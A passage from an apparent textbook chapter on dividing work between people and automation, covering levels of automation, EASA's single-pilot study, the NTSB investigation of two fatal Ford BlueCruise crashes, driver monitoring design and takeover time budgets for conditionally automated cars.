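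Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI tools meant to support a decision often end up automating it, which leaves the person as a passive supervisor.

Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had begun with strict definitions of levels of automation for their pilots. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which do not form a single scale from low to high. The airlines later dropped the levels from their policies and let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

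David Kaber, an American human factors researcher, defends levels of automation as handy and as the best tool his field can currently offer designers. Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021), in *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, report his further point that the classic schemes did not cover machines that set their own objectives. Levels and stages are still convenient for describing a design, as in the lane-change table, but they are a weak basis for predicting how people will perform with it.

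Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, objects that on a scale from human control to automation, designers must give up one to get the other. He puts them on separate axes instead. A piano gives the player high control with little automation, while an airbag is highly automated and gives nobody control, since it must inflate before anyone can react. A surgical robot can have both, because its automation lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. He also warns of dangers at the extremes. His example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX's nose-down system, and devices that stop a drunk driver from starting a car are a remedy for too much human control.

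By this standard, the lane change that the driver chooses looks good, because the car does most of the work and the driver still decides. But Shneiderman argues from examples and offers no way to measure either axis. Designers can use his diagram to look for options they had missed, but not to determine which of two reasonable designs is better.

### Filling in an interdependence table

Matthew Johnson and colleagues (2014) proposed designing for interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other during a job. The designer breaks the job into small tasks and lists the abilities each task requires. For each ability, the designer rates how well one party could provide it and how much the other could help, then swaps the roles and rates them again.

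The performer gets one of four ratings: can do all the work, can do it all but not fully reliably, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it. The supporter also gets one of four: help would improve efficiency, help would improve reliability, help is essential, or cannot help. The last column lists what the design must provide to make that help possible. Here is part of a table for the lane change, with illustrative ratings.

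| Ability needed | Car performs, driver supports | Driver performs, car supports | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a fast vehicle behind | Car: not fully reliable. Driver: improves reliability | Driver: not fully reliable. Car: improves reliability | A display of what the rear radar detects and whether it is working |
| Judge whether another driver is about to pull out | Car: needs help. Driver: essential | Driver: not fully reliable. Car: improves reliability | A quick way to tell the car to wait |
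| Decide whether the move is worth making | Car: needs help. Driver: essential | Driver: can do it all. Car: improves efficiency | The distance to the next exit, shown before the move |
| Steer into the gap | Car: can do it all. Driver: improves reliability | Driver: can do it all. Car: improves reliability | A way to cancel, with a predictable return to the lane |

In the first row, neither the car nor the driver is fully reliable alone, but each can catch some of the other's misses. An ordinary function allocation would have given the task to one of them. The table instead leads to a requirement for a display that shows whether the radar is working, which would have helped with the motorcycle.

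Johnson and colleagues group these requirements under observability, predictability and directability. The person and the machine should each be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and influence what it does. A designer can also look for rows where the performer is unreliable and nobody can help, since one mistake there may be enough to cause an accident.

Shneiderman disagrees with Johnson and colleagues that computers should be described as teammates or partners, and wants designers to treat them as tools that people control. The table is useful on either view. Its main weakness is that the ratings depend on the designer's judgement and describe what people can do, not what they will do. For example, a driver who is able to check the mirror may no longer be doing so after two hours.

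The division of work can also change during use. Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies in which the person or the machine could shift work between them. By her approximate figures, shifting work lowered workload by 0.5 standard deviations and improved safety-related measures, such as noticing critical events, by 0.3 standard deviations, compared with a fixed division or manual work. The gains were largest when shifts responded to the person's state, such as high workload, and smallest when they responded to poor performance. Frequent or unexplained shifts can bring back mode confusion, so the person needs to see when the division changes and be able to reverse it quickly.

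### Flying an airliner while the other pilot sleeps

Large passenger aircraft in Europe must have two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. A possible later step, single-pilot operations, would have one pilot for the whole flight. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, describes the first idea as a way to stretch limits on duty hours by giving pilots longer rest in flight. It objects that both ideas take highly qualified safety professionals off the flight deck.

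EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, commissioned a study of the two ideas. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, conducted a large survey and ran two simulator experiments. One, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other, in an A350 simulator, examined workload, situation awareness and decision-making, both in normal flight and when something failed (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*).

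Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examine solo periods, which would last 120 to 150 minutes and in which one pilot flies while the other rests. If a problem arises, the lone pilot has to handle it, wake the other pilot and explain the situation, which adds work when the workload is already highest. When solo periods ended early in the A320 simulator, crews reported difficulty working as a crew again. The resting pilot had just woken up and had been unaware of the state of the flight for a long time.

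The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on performance in these cases, but few pilots took part, and earlier research suggests allowing up to 35 minutes for recovery. In the experiments on managing failures, most pilots struggled to follow the rule that a newly woken pilot should wait before helping. Several said a fixed waiting time would not work in real operations, particularly if the resting pilot was the captain.

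EASA concluded in 2025 that a study could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with current cockpits, one pilot in the cruise was as safe as two. The agency's main concerns were detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks, and physiological needs such as toilet breaks. Most of these would not appear on a list of flying tasks. A second pilot catches the first one's slips and notices if they fall ill, which an autopilot does not do even if it can fly the whole cruise.

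The study could not judge how well the systems planned to support a lone pilot would work, because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of them. Its conclusion therefore does not show that the arrangement is unsafe.

EASA now wants to develop "smart cockpit" technology, including systems that monitor pilots' alertness, and prove its benefit in normal two-pilot flights before considering smaller crews. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reported that the agency had paused its work on new rules. Dubois called this a change of heart in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, although EASA said the result was in line with expectations. In July 2025, AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* reported that Airbus was likely to continue its research.

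### Rules for dividing the work

Designers should never give a person only the task of watching for rare failures. Both Bainbridge's argument about monitoring and the lumberjack results support this. Designers should give the person a regular part of the work that keeps them informed, such as choosing when to change lanes. If no such part exists, designers should make the machine able to reach a safe state by itself and should not count the person as the backup.

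Designers should automate the gathering and analysis of information before automating decisions. The evidence for this rule is good for simpler tasks but weaker for expert work. If the machine does make decisions, the system should be designed so that nothing dangerous happens when the person fails to respond. A machine that waits for approval is usually safer than one that acts unless the person vetoes it within a few seconds, provided that waiting is itself safe.

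Designers should add up the time a person needs to notice a problem, understand it and act, and compare the total with the time the problem allows. If there isn't enough time, the machine needs the automatic response that Bainbridge called for, and its makers must test it accordingly. For a distant spacecraft, the total should include the communication delay.

Designers should list the tasks that the automation creates, including setting it up, checking it, briefing a colleague and recovering from its mistakes. They should then check that the person can do all of them at the worst moment of a shift, such as when a pilot who has been flying alone faces a failure alongside a colleague who has just woken up.

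Before removing a person, designers should observe what that person does besides operating the controls, because a task list compiled from the manual will leave out much of the checking and noticing that a second person does. They then have to provide for each of those contributions another way or keep the person.

Where the machine and the person check each other, the two checks should not depend on the same sensor. If dirt on the radar causes a car to miss a motorcycle behind it, a driver relying on a display fed by that radar will miss it too. The driver could still see the motorcycle in a mirror.

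## How can a driver who must supervise be kept attentive?

Partial automation leaves drivers to watch for rare failures, a job that people do badly. Carmakers still sell it widely, and drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with Ford's BlueCruise system since 2021 (Dnistran, *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). To keep these drivers attentive, designers mostly rely on sensors that monitor them and warnings that return their attention to the road.

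Both failed in two fatal crashes in 2024, each involving a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reconstructed the crashes largely from the cars' own records in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

### San Antonio and Philadelphia

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was visible from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at that speed. A driver further ahead had seen the Honda and changed lanes.

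The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, according to the car's monitoring camera, he alternated between looking at the screen, for 4 seconds in total, and the road, for 1 second in total and never more than 0.4 seconds at a time. The software rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told police. Two weeks later he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention, which fits Endsley's finding that people judge their own awareness badly.

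Eight days after that crash, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Hyundai's driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota, and both men died.

The camera registered the Ford's driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact, and the software rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone. When investigators asked a stand-in driver in the same model of car to look at a phone held in his line of sight to the road, the software consistently recorded him as looking at the road.

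She had also been drinking, and NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. A blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis. A car in front of her had swerved around the Hyundai and may have hidden it from her until late. Investigators could not tell how long she had a clear view, because the Ford stored only two seconds of data about the traffic ahead. They still thought an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to start avoiding the Hyundai.

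### Why neither car braked

Each car had two systems that could have braked. One was adaptive cruise control, which BlueCruise uses to control speed and maintain distance from the vehicle ahead. Ford designed it so that, when the car is travelling above 65 mph, it does not slow for stationary vehicles. Sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, especially at long range, and Ford wanted to avoid unnecessary braking in fast traffic. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

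The other was automatic emergency braking, which is meant to act when a collision is close. It was switched on in both cars but did not request braking in either. In Philadelphia, the forward camera detected no threat. The system detected the stationary Hyundai from combined radar and camera data only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, and braking requires 5. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored this information recorded nothing about the crash. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to brake for a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling at high speed at night.

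Ford nevertheless allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. At night, between 65 and 80 mph, the driver was the only safeguard that Ford expected to work against a stopped car.

The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to drivers who did not respond because they were distracted and relied too much on the automation. It also attributed the Philadelphia crash to alcohol. In San Antonio, it listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing cause.

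### How driver monitoring works

A monitoring camera films the driver's face. Software estimates the direction of the head and eyes and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell. On the Mach-E, only the windscreen counts as attentive. This detects a driver who is reading a message in their lap, but the system measures only where the eyes point, so a driver who is daydreaming can face the road for minutes and still be classed as attentive.

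An older method measures torque, the slight twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel. BlueCruise also has a mode that requires hands on the wheel, and it first warns the driver after 15 seconds without torque. The sensor may miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel, and a driver can avoid warnings by nudging the wheel now and then while watching a video. The automation can also stay on for long periods without detecting torque. Before the 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, the Tesla's Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected torque for a total of 25 seconds.

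Some drivers deliberately fool the sensors, and safety organisations now test how well cars resist this.

Drowsiness is even harder to detect. Ford has a separate feature that infers drowsiness from variations in how a person steers, so the feature doesn't work while the car is steering.

When the software detects inattention, it warns the driver in stages. On the Mach-E, the car first shows a message on the instrument display after the driver has looked away for five seconds, and adds a chime unless the driver is already looking at that display. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning they can feel, and finally slows to about 6 mph or stops. Some carmakers add a lockout, which prevents a driver who keeps ignoring warnings from using the automation for a period or for the rest of the trip. A lockout gives drivers a reason to avoid warnings that they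 could otherwise answer with a glance.

Ford's five-second timer was seriously flawed because it restarted whenever the camera detected a look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds. The San Antonio driver spent four of the last five seconds looking away, but his longest look at the screen in that time was 1.6 seconds, so he was never close to triggering another warning.

A fifth of a second is not enough to notice a stopped car on an empty road. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues (2019) in which people could spot obvious hazards in clips of about a quarter to half a second, but half of the clips contained a hazard. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, which is much more like a motorway late at night, people who saw the scenes briefly missed 57% of the hazards.

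Long looks away from the road also slow drivers' responses once they look back. In a driving simulator, Horrey and Wickens (2007) made a hazard appear about 2.5 seconds from collision, just as drivers looked back at the road. After looks inside the car of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond and nobody crashed. After looks of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds on average and some crashed. The participants steered by hand, so the results may understate the delay for someone whose car is steering.

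Better thresholds alone might not have saved the Honda's driver. The second warning in San Antonio came when the Honda was about 880 feet ahead and in plain view. The Ford's driver must have looked up to end the warning, and then he went back to the screen. The chime was a prompt to look at the road, but it gave him no reason to think anything was there. A system that responded to two warnings in 21 seconds by slowing the car or ending hands-free driving might have done more.

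### Looking at the hazard and still hitting it

A driver can satisfy sensors that track the eyes and the hands and still crash. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track. The researchers told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept them looking ahead. After about half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation would not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit it, many with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

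These drivers saw the obstacle but waited, apparently because they had come to expect the car to deal with it. People on a test track may also trust the experimenters to keep them safe, so the 28% is a poor estimate of what would happen on a public road. The result still matters for design because no camera or torque sensor would have flagged a problem before the crash. Explaining the limits in advance did not prevent the crashes either, which suggests that owner's manuals and dealership demonstrations will not do much.

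### What drivers do on ordinary roads

Studies of everyday driving by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, do not support selling partial automation as a safety feature. Cicchino (2024) compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW models with and without partial automation, all of which had features such as automatic emergency braking. After adjusting for other differences, she found no reduction in crashes from partial automation. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the study is weak evidence about newer hands-free systems with cameras.

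NTSB also cites several studies which found that when the car is steering, drivers do more unrelated tasks, such as using phones and screens, and look away from the road for longer. Reagan and colleagues (2025) compared older and newer systems from the same carmaker, and found that drivers did considerably more of these tasks with the newer ones, which could steer for longer without interruption. This is what Endsley's automation conundrum predicts, and it means that improving the steering can make drivers supervise it less well.

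In another study (Mueller et al., 2025), drivers used a system that required hands on the wheel. On average, they received a first warning for having their hands off every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at 65 mph, so they clearly were not using the system as the manufacturer intended.

Owners' beliefs about their cars also vary by make. In a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), the share of owners comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. More comfortable owners also reported doing more non-driving activities. All three groups had to supervise their cars, so something about the design, the marketing or the buyers led them to understand that duty very differently.

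Neither this evidence nor official US records can yet provide a fatal crash rate for hands-free driving. Manufacturers must report serious crashes that involve partial automation, but only once they learn of them. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an owners' forum. It heard about the Philadelphia crash from investigators a month after it happened. A billion miles with few reported deaths may therefore reflect safe driving, easy roads, missing reports or a mixture of these.

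### Limits on speed and road type

Designers can also rely less on the driver's attention by restricting where and how fast the automation works. Ford's hands-free mode runs only on mapped motorways, which Ford calls Blue Zones, and this keeps it away from most junctions and pedestrians. The NTSB praised this restriction because the car enforces it, rather than the driver. However, both crashes happened inside Blue Zones. Cars break down on motorways too, and the Philadelphia work zone still met Ford's criteria despite its narrower lanes.

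Ford's limits on speed were much looser. One feature read speed limit signs and adjusted the cruising speed, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. The Philadelphia car was 27 mph over, so investigators inferred that the feature was off. Had it been on, it could still have permitted 65 mph in a 45 mph zone. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, BlueCruise worked at up to 113 mph on most roads with suitable lane markings.

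Speed affected almost every other factor in these crashes. At 45 mph instead of 72, the view along the Philadelphia road would have lasted 7.9 seconds rather than about five, if no traffic had blocked it, and the car would have had about 40% of the kinetic energy. Its emergency braking would also have been more likely to help, because it had performed well in tests at up to about 50 mph.

From September 2029, a US standard will require emergency braking in most new cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least to activate at up to 90 mph. NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. It cites research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end impact at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

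Until cars can do this, a sensible rule is to cap the automation at the speed its sensors can handle. For the 2022 Mach-E, that would have meant no more than 65 mph, and probably less at night. This would annoy drivers on roads with a 70 mph limit, and many would switch the system off. Given the IIHS crash data, driving without it would be less convenient but probably not much less safe.

### The recommendations and Ford's reply

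The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. The monitoring should add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at an object in front of it, and time its warnings to minimize how long the driver looks away. The board made the same request to Ford. It also wanted new cars to record when the automation was on and what warnings it gave, and to notify the manufacturer after a serious crash.

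Drivers of the 2022 Mach-E could turn off emergency braking while BlueCruise was running, although it came back on the next time they started the car. Neither driver had turned it off, but the board saw no good reason to allow it when the driver's attention is likely to be at its lowest. The board told Ford to keep emergency braking on while BlueCruise is running and to set tighter speed tolerances. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds and designs that keep drivers engaged.

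It also repeated an earlier call for technology in new cars that detects alcohol impairment. Congress had ordered a rule on this by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline.

Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor, according to Noble's *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations. It also said that emergency braking and the speed feature were not found to be factors, and that drivers must now have emergency braking on to use BlueCruise version 1.4 or later.

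The point about alcohol is fair for Philadelphia. In San Antonio, however, the driver of the stopped Honda had been drinking, and police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford's driver. The claim about the two features is hard to reconcile with the board's findings, which list the emergency braking among the contributing causes in San Antonio and the poor integration of the speed feature among those in Philadelphia. Ford is probably right that nothing broke. The timer, the 65 mph cut-off and the speed tolerance all worked as its engineers intended, but the board criticized those design choices.

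Shepardson, writing for Reuters, quotes the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the newer software would not have changed the outcome. He also reports that NHTSA had three investigations into BlueCruise pending in March 2026. CBT News reports that the agency upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, in January 2025.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

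Europe has moved faster: since July 2026, every new car in the European Union must monitor the driver's gaze and warn a distracted driver, whether the person or the car is steering. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, sets stricter criteria for its top marks. The table compares these criteria with the system in the two crashes, using details from the NTSB.

| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP criteria |
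|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 seconds in total within any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone use at the wheel | Missed when the phone was in line with the road | Detection required in set positions |

The board estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That is over Euro NCAP's limit, so a system that met Euro NCAP's criteria would probably have warned him at least once more, unless he reset the count by looking at the road for two full seconds.

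UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, requires partial automation systems (officially "driver control assistance systems") to check that the driver is engaged. It applies in the many countries that use UN vehicle rules. It is still disputed whether regulators should approve systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

The case for approving cameras in place of hands on the wheel is that a camera measures attention more directly, and that the drivers who crashed in Victor's study had their hands on the wheel. But a driver whose hands are already there has less to do before steering, and free hands can pick up a phone, as the Philadelphia driver's apparently did. The two crashes don't settle the question, because nobody knows what the drivers would have done if the system had required their hands on the wheel. The evidence suggests that regulators should not accept a camera as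 a replacement until it passes tests for detecting phone use and repeated short glances.

A US investigation concerns openpilot, driver assistance software from comma.ai that owners run on a device added to their existing car. The recommendations made after the Ford crashes apply to new vehicles, so they would not cover an add-on like this. Openpilot's code is public, so outsiders can examine how it monitors drivers. They can also alter it, and a rule that applies only at the factory cannot address those changes.

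### Objections to monitoring drivers

Stricter monitoring will produce more false alarms. A careful driver checks the mirrors and looks over a shoulder, and a system that counts only looking through the windscreen as attention will treat these glances as distraction. Euro NCAP's limit allows some of them, since a driver who looks at the mirrors for one second in every six accumulates only five seconds in 30. Heavy traffic or a complicated interchange could push a good driver closer to the limit. Designers could reduce the problem by not counting mirror glances as distraction when the driver is about to change lanes.

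Warning fatigue is a bigger concern. At one warning every 3.2 miles, a driver hears about 19 on a 60-mile trip, and on almost every trip none of them corresponds to a real danger. The driver learns that the sound means "touch the wheel" and responds without thinking, much as a supervisor comes to approve harmless routes with a click. Louder warnings would not fix this. Consequences that build up over a trip, such as a lower maximum speed and then a lockout, are more promising because the driver cannot clear them with a glance. But they could also push some people to disable the monitoring or buy a car with less strict monitoring, which is a reason to set the requirements by regulation.

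The privacy objection also has some force. A camera films the driver's face whenever the system is in use. Ford's cars stored a picture from just before each crash, and one of Ford's data programmes sent the company records of when drivers in selected cars looked away. An insurer or a court could want such records. Owners had to agree to share data when they first activated BlueCruise, though they could opt out later and keep using the system.

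To warn a driver, a car needs to store only about the last half-minute of data, and it doesn't have to send any of it to the manufacturer. What it stores after a crash is a separate decision. The board's proposal for recording covers warnings, faults and whether the automation was on, but not video. Investigators currently need the manufacturer's help to read even that data, which protects the driver's privacy but leaves the company in control of evidence about its own product.

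Carmakers also argue that the driver is responsible and that no sensor can make someone behave. The driver is legally responsible in most places, but that does not make people better at supervising. The NTSB holds that warnings and instructions have limited effect, and that a stronger approach is to design the driving itself to keep the person involved.

One way to keep a supervising driver attentive is shared steering, in which the car yields easily to small movements of the wheel and keeps to the lane less precisely. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that this improved engagement, and the board suggests that drivers stay alert because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. Shared steering follows the rule of giving the person a regular part of the work. However, carmakers would have to sell a system that feels worse, and it helps only when drivers have their hands on the wheel.

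Carmakers are instead extending supervised automation to more complex driving. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that the next BlueCruise will handle motorway interchanges and merges, and that Ford, Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Rivian are working on supervised systems for ordinary streets, like the one Tesla already sells. Drivers will have to watch for pedestrians and traffic lights as well as stopped cars, while seeing fewer reminders that the automation can fail.

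## How much warning does a person need to take back control?

Under conditional automation (SAE Level 3), the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control. The designer has to work out how long the driver needs to do so. Takeover time is the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first deliberate control input. The time budget is the time from the request to the moment the automation reaches its limit.

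### From the request to stable driving

In this example, which uses invented timings, a car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres a second) towards a crash that blocks its lane. It issues a takeover request when the crash is seven seconds, or 194 metres, away. The driver, who is reading a tablet, looks up after 0.8 seconds, and by 2 seconds has put the tablet down and taken hold of the wheel. They check the road and the mirror, and at 3 seconds they start to steer into the next lane. By then the car has covered 83 metres and has 111 left. The lane change takes another three seconds, which leaves one second to spare, and the driver needs a little longer to settle the car's speed and position. Researchers measure most of these steps.

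Researchers don't agree on which step ends the takeover time. The international standard ISO 21959 ends it when manual driving starts. Some researchers take that to mean when the driver puts their hands on the wheel or presses a button, and others take it to mean the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) uses the first deliberate input, which researchers usually detect when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. It notes that the time people take to get physically ready varies little between situations, perhaps because getting ready is close to a reflex. The time to the first deliberate input also includes understanding the situation and choosing what to do.

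For the driver with the tablet, one definition gives 2 seconds and the other gives 3. The difference also matters for the car's software. If the car gives up control as soon as it senses hands on the wheel, the driver is still working out what is wrong. The software also should not count an accidental knock of the wheel as a takeover.

### What 129 studies measured

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It collected 520 average take-over times, each for one group of people in one set of conditions. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

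Some experiments compared two conditions directly. The table gives the average difference that each change made to takeover time.

| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having closed eyes instead of being alert with no task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
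| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes, anticipation and signal type each rest on five or fewer studies. The size of some effects also depends on the method of analysis. Zhang and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all the data and estimated that holding a device added about 0.6 seconds to a typical urgent takeover, less than half the figure in the table.

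People take longer to take back control when they have more time, and this is often sensible. A driver who has 15 seconds can check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the controls. In the statistical model, the same takeover took 2.15 seconds on average when a collision was close and 3.43 seconds when it was not. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat a short takeover time as a goal in itself. Several of the experiments they reviewed found that people with little time responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard.

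Holding a device slows a takeover because moving the arms from a phone to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if takeovers can be urgent, and that a mounted screen could be safer.

The practice effect influences the averages because in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions, so many of the measured takeovers were not their first. An owner whose car has driven without trouble for three months has had no such practice. Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, possibly because older drivers are more cautious and so start sooner.

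### Why the average is a poor guide

A warning time based on the mean would be too short for many drivers, and a few people take far longer than the rest. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which younger drivers were reading when the request came. They took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 100 metres in 3.61 seconds.

Estimating how many drivers would need much longer requires an assumption about how takeover times are distributed. They have a long tail on the slow side, so a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a reasonable choice. For a mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the bell curve has variance σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) and mean μ = ln(*m*) − σ²/2. Here σ is about 0.47 and μ about 1.17. The logarithm of 7 is 1.95, which is 1.65 standard deviations above μ, so about 5%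 of drivers would need more than 7 seconds.

So about one driver in 20 would take more than 7 seconds to make a deliberate input, and the car travels 194 metres in 7 seconds. The 99th percentile is about 9.6 seconds, or 267 metres. Older drivers in the same experiment averaged 4.33 seconds, and by the same calculation 8% of them would take more than 7 seconds.

The log-normal shape is an assumption that nobody has checked against these drivers' individual times. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 3% of drivers beyond 7 seconds. The experiment also involved little urgency, so some of the slow drivers could probably have moved faster if a crash had been close. But the calculation leaves out drivers who never respond, and including them would make the result worse. They have no takeover time, and Zhang and colleagues note that the published averages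 omit them. They also warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot show what time budget is safe.

### Adding a buffer

A driver who first steers at 6.9 seconds has technically taken over within a 7-second budget and will still hit the crash. The budget must therefore cover the manoeuvre as well as the takeover time. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and expressed this as a rule:

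time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first deliberate input. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds from ten experiments that recommended a budget. The recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because some researchers wanted to avoid collisions while others asked people what felt comfortable.

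The next table applies the log-normal assumption to the younger readers and counts a buffer of less than 5 seconds as too short.

| Time budget | Distance at 100 km/h | No deliberate input in time | Less than 5 seconds left for the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 194 metres | 5% | 85% |
| 10 seconds | 278 metres | 0.8% | 18% |
| 12 seconds | 333 metres | 0.3% | 5% |

The widely used 7-second budget looks poor on this measure. The last column shows how many drivers would have to hurry, assuming that a shorter budget didn't make them start sooner. It is not a forecast of crashes, because many people manage with less than 5 seconds.

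Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve as the time budget grows past the predicted takeover time, then worsen as it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who looks up and sees an empty road may treat the request as a false alarm and go back to their film. In an experiment with two-stage warnings, people paid more attention to their other task when the stages were 9 seconds apart than when they were 7 seconds apart.

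The evidence for the declining side of the curve is weaker than for the rising side. Liang and colleagues describe the relationship as qualitative, and say that most of the decline is in comfort and efficiency, while safety stays high. One experiment they cite found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. A designer who is unsure should probably allow too much time rather than too little, and explain why a request comes early so that it does not look like a mistake.

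### Fitting the budget to the driver

A fixed time budget gives the same warning to someone gazing out of the window and someone typing a message in heavy traffic. With an adaptive budget, the car would predict how much time the driver needs for each takeover and issue the request early enough to allow for it. To do this, it would need to estimate how busy the road is and what the driver is doing.

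Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested how large the buffer should be. They put 57 people aged 18 to 72 in a driving simulator, which drove them along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while they did a memory task at one of three levels of difficulty. Three beeps and a written message then told them to take over, seven seconds before the car would reach a crash. Each person did this nine times, with 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre, and afterwards said how much more or less time they would have liked.

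Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic people braked harder, turned the wheel further and felt less safe. People with 5 to 6 seconds left after their first input drove most smoothly and were most satisfied, while those who completed the manoeuvre in under a second tended to rush or overreact. Most wanted more than 7 seconds in total. Liang and colleagues used these preferences to derive a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of up to 3 seconds and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. A driver with a predicted time of 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds of warning, and one with 4 seconds would get 9.30.

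This rule needs more testing before a carmaker uses it. Every drive had the same 7-second budget, so the only people with a 5-second buffer were those who had responded within 2 seconds. They may have driven well because they were quick or found the situation easy, not mainly because they had more time. The experiment also couldn't show whether 8 seconds of buffer would have been better than 6. The rule also has an awkward step, because a driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets about 0.85 seconds less than one with a predicted time of 2.9.

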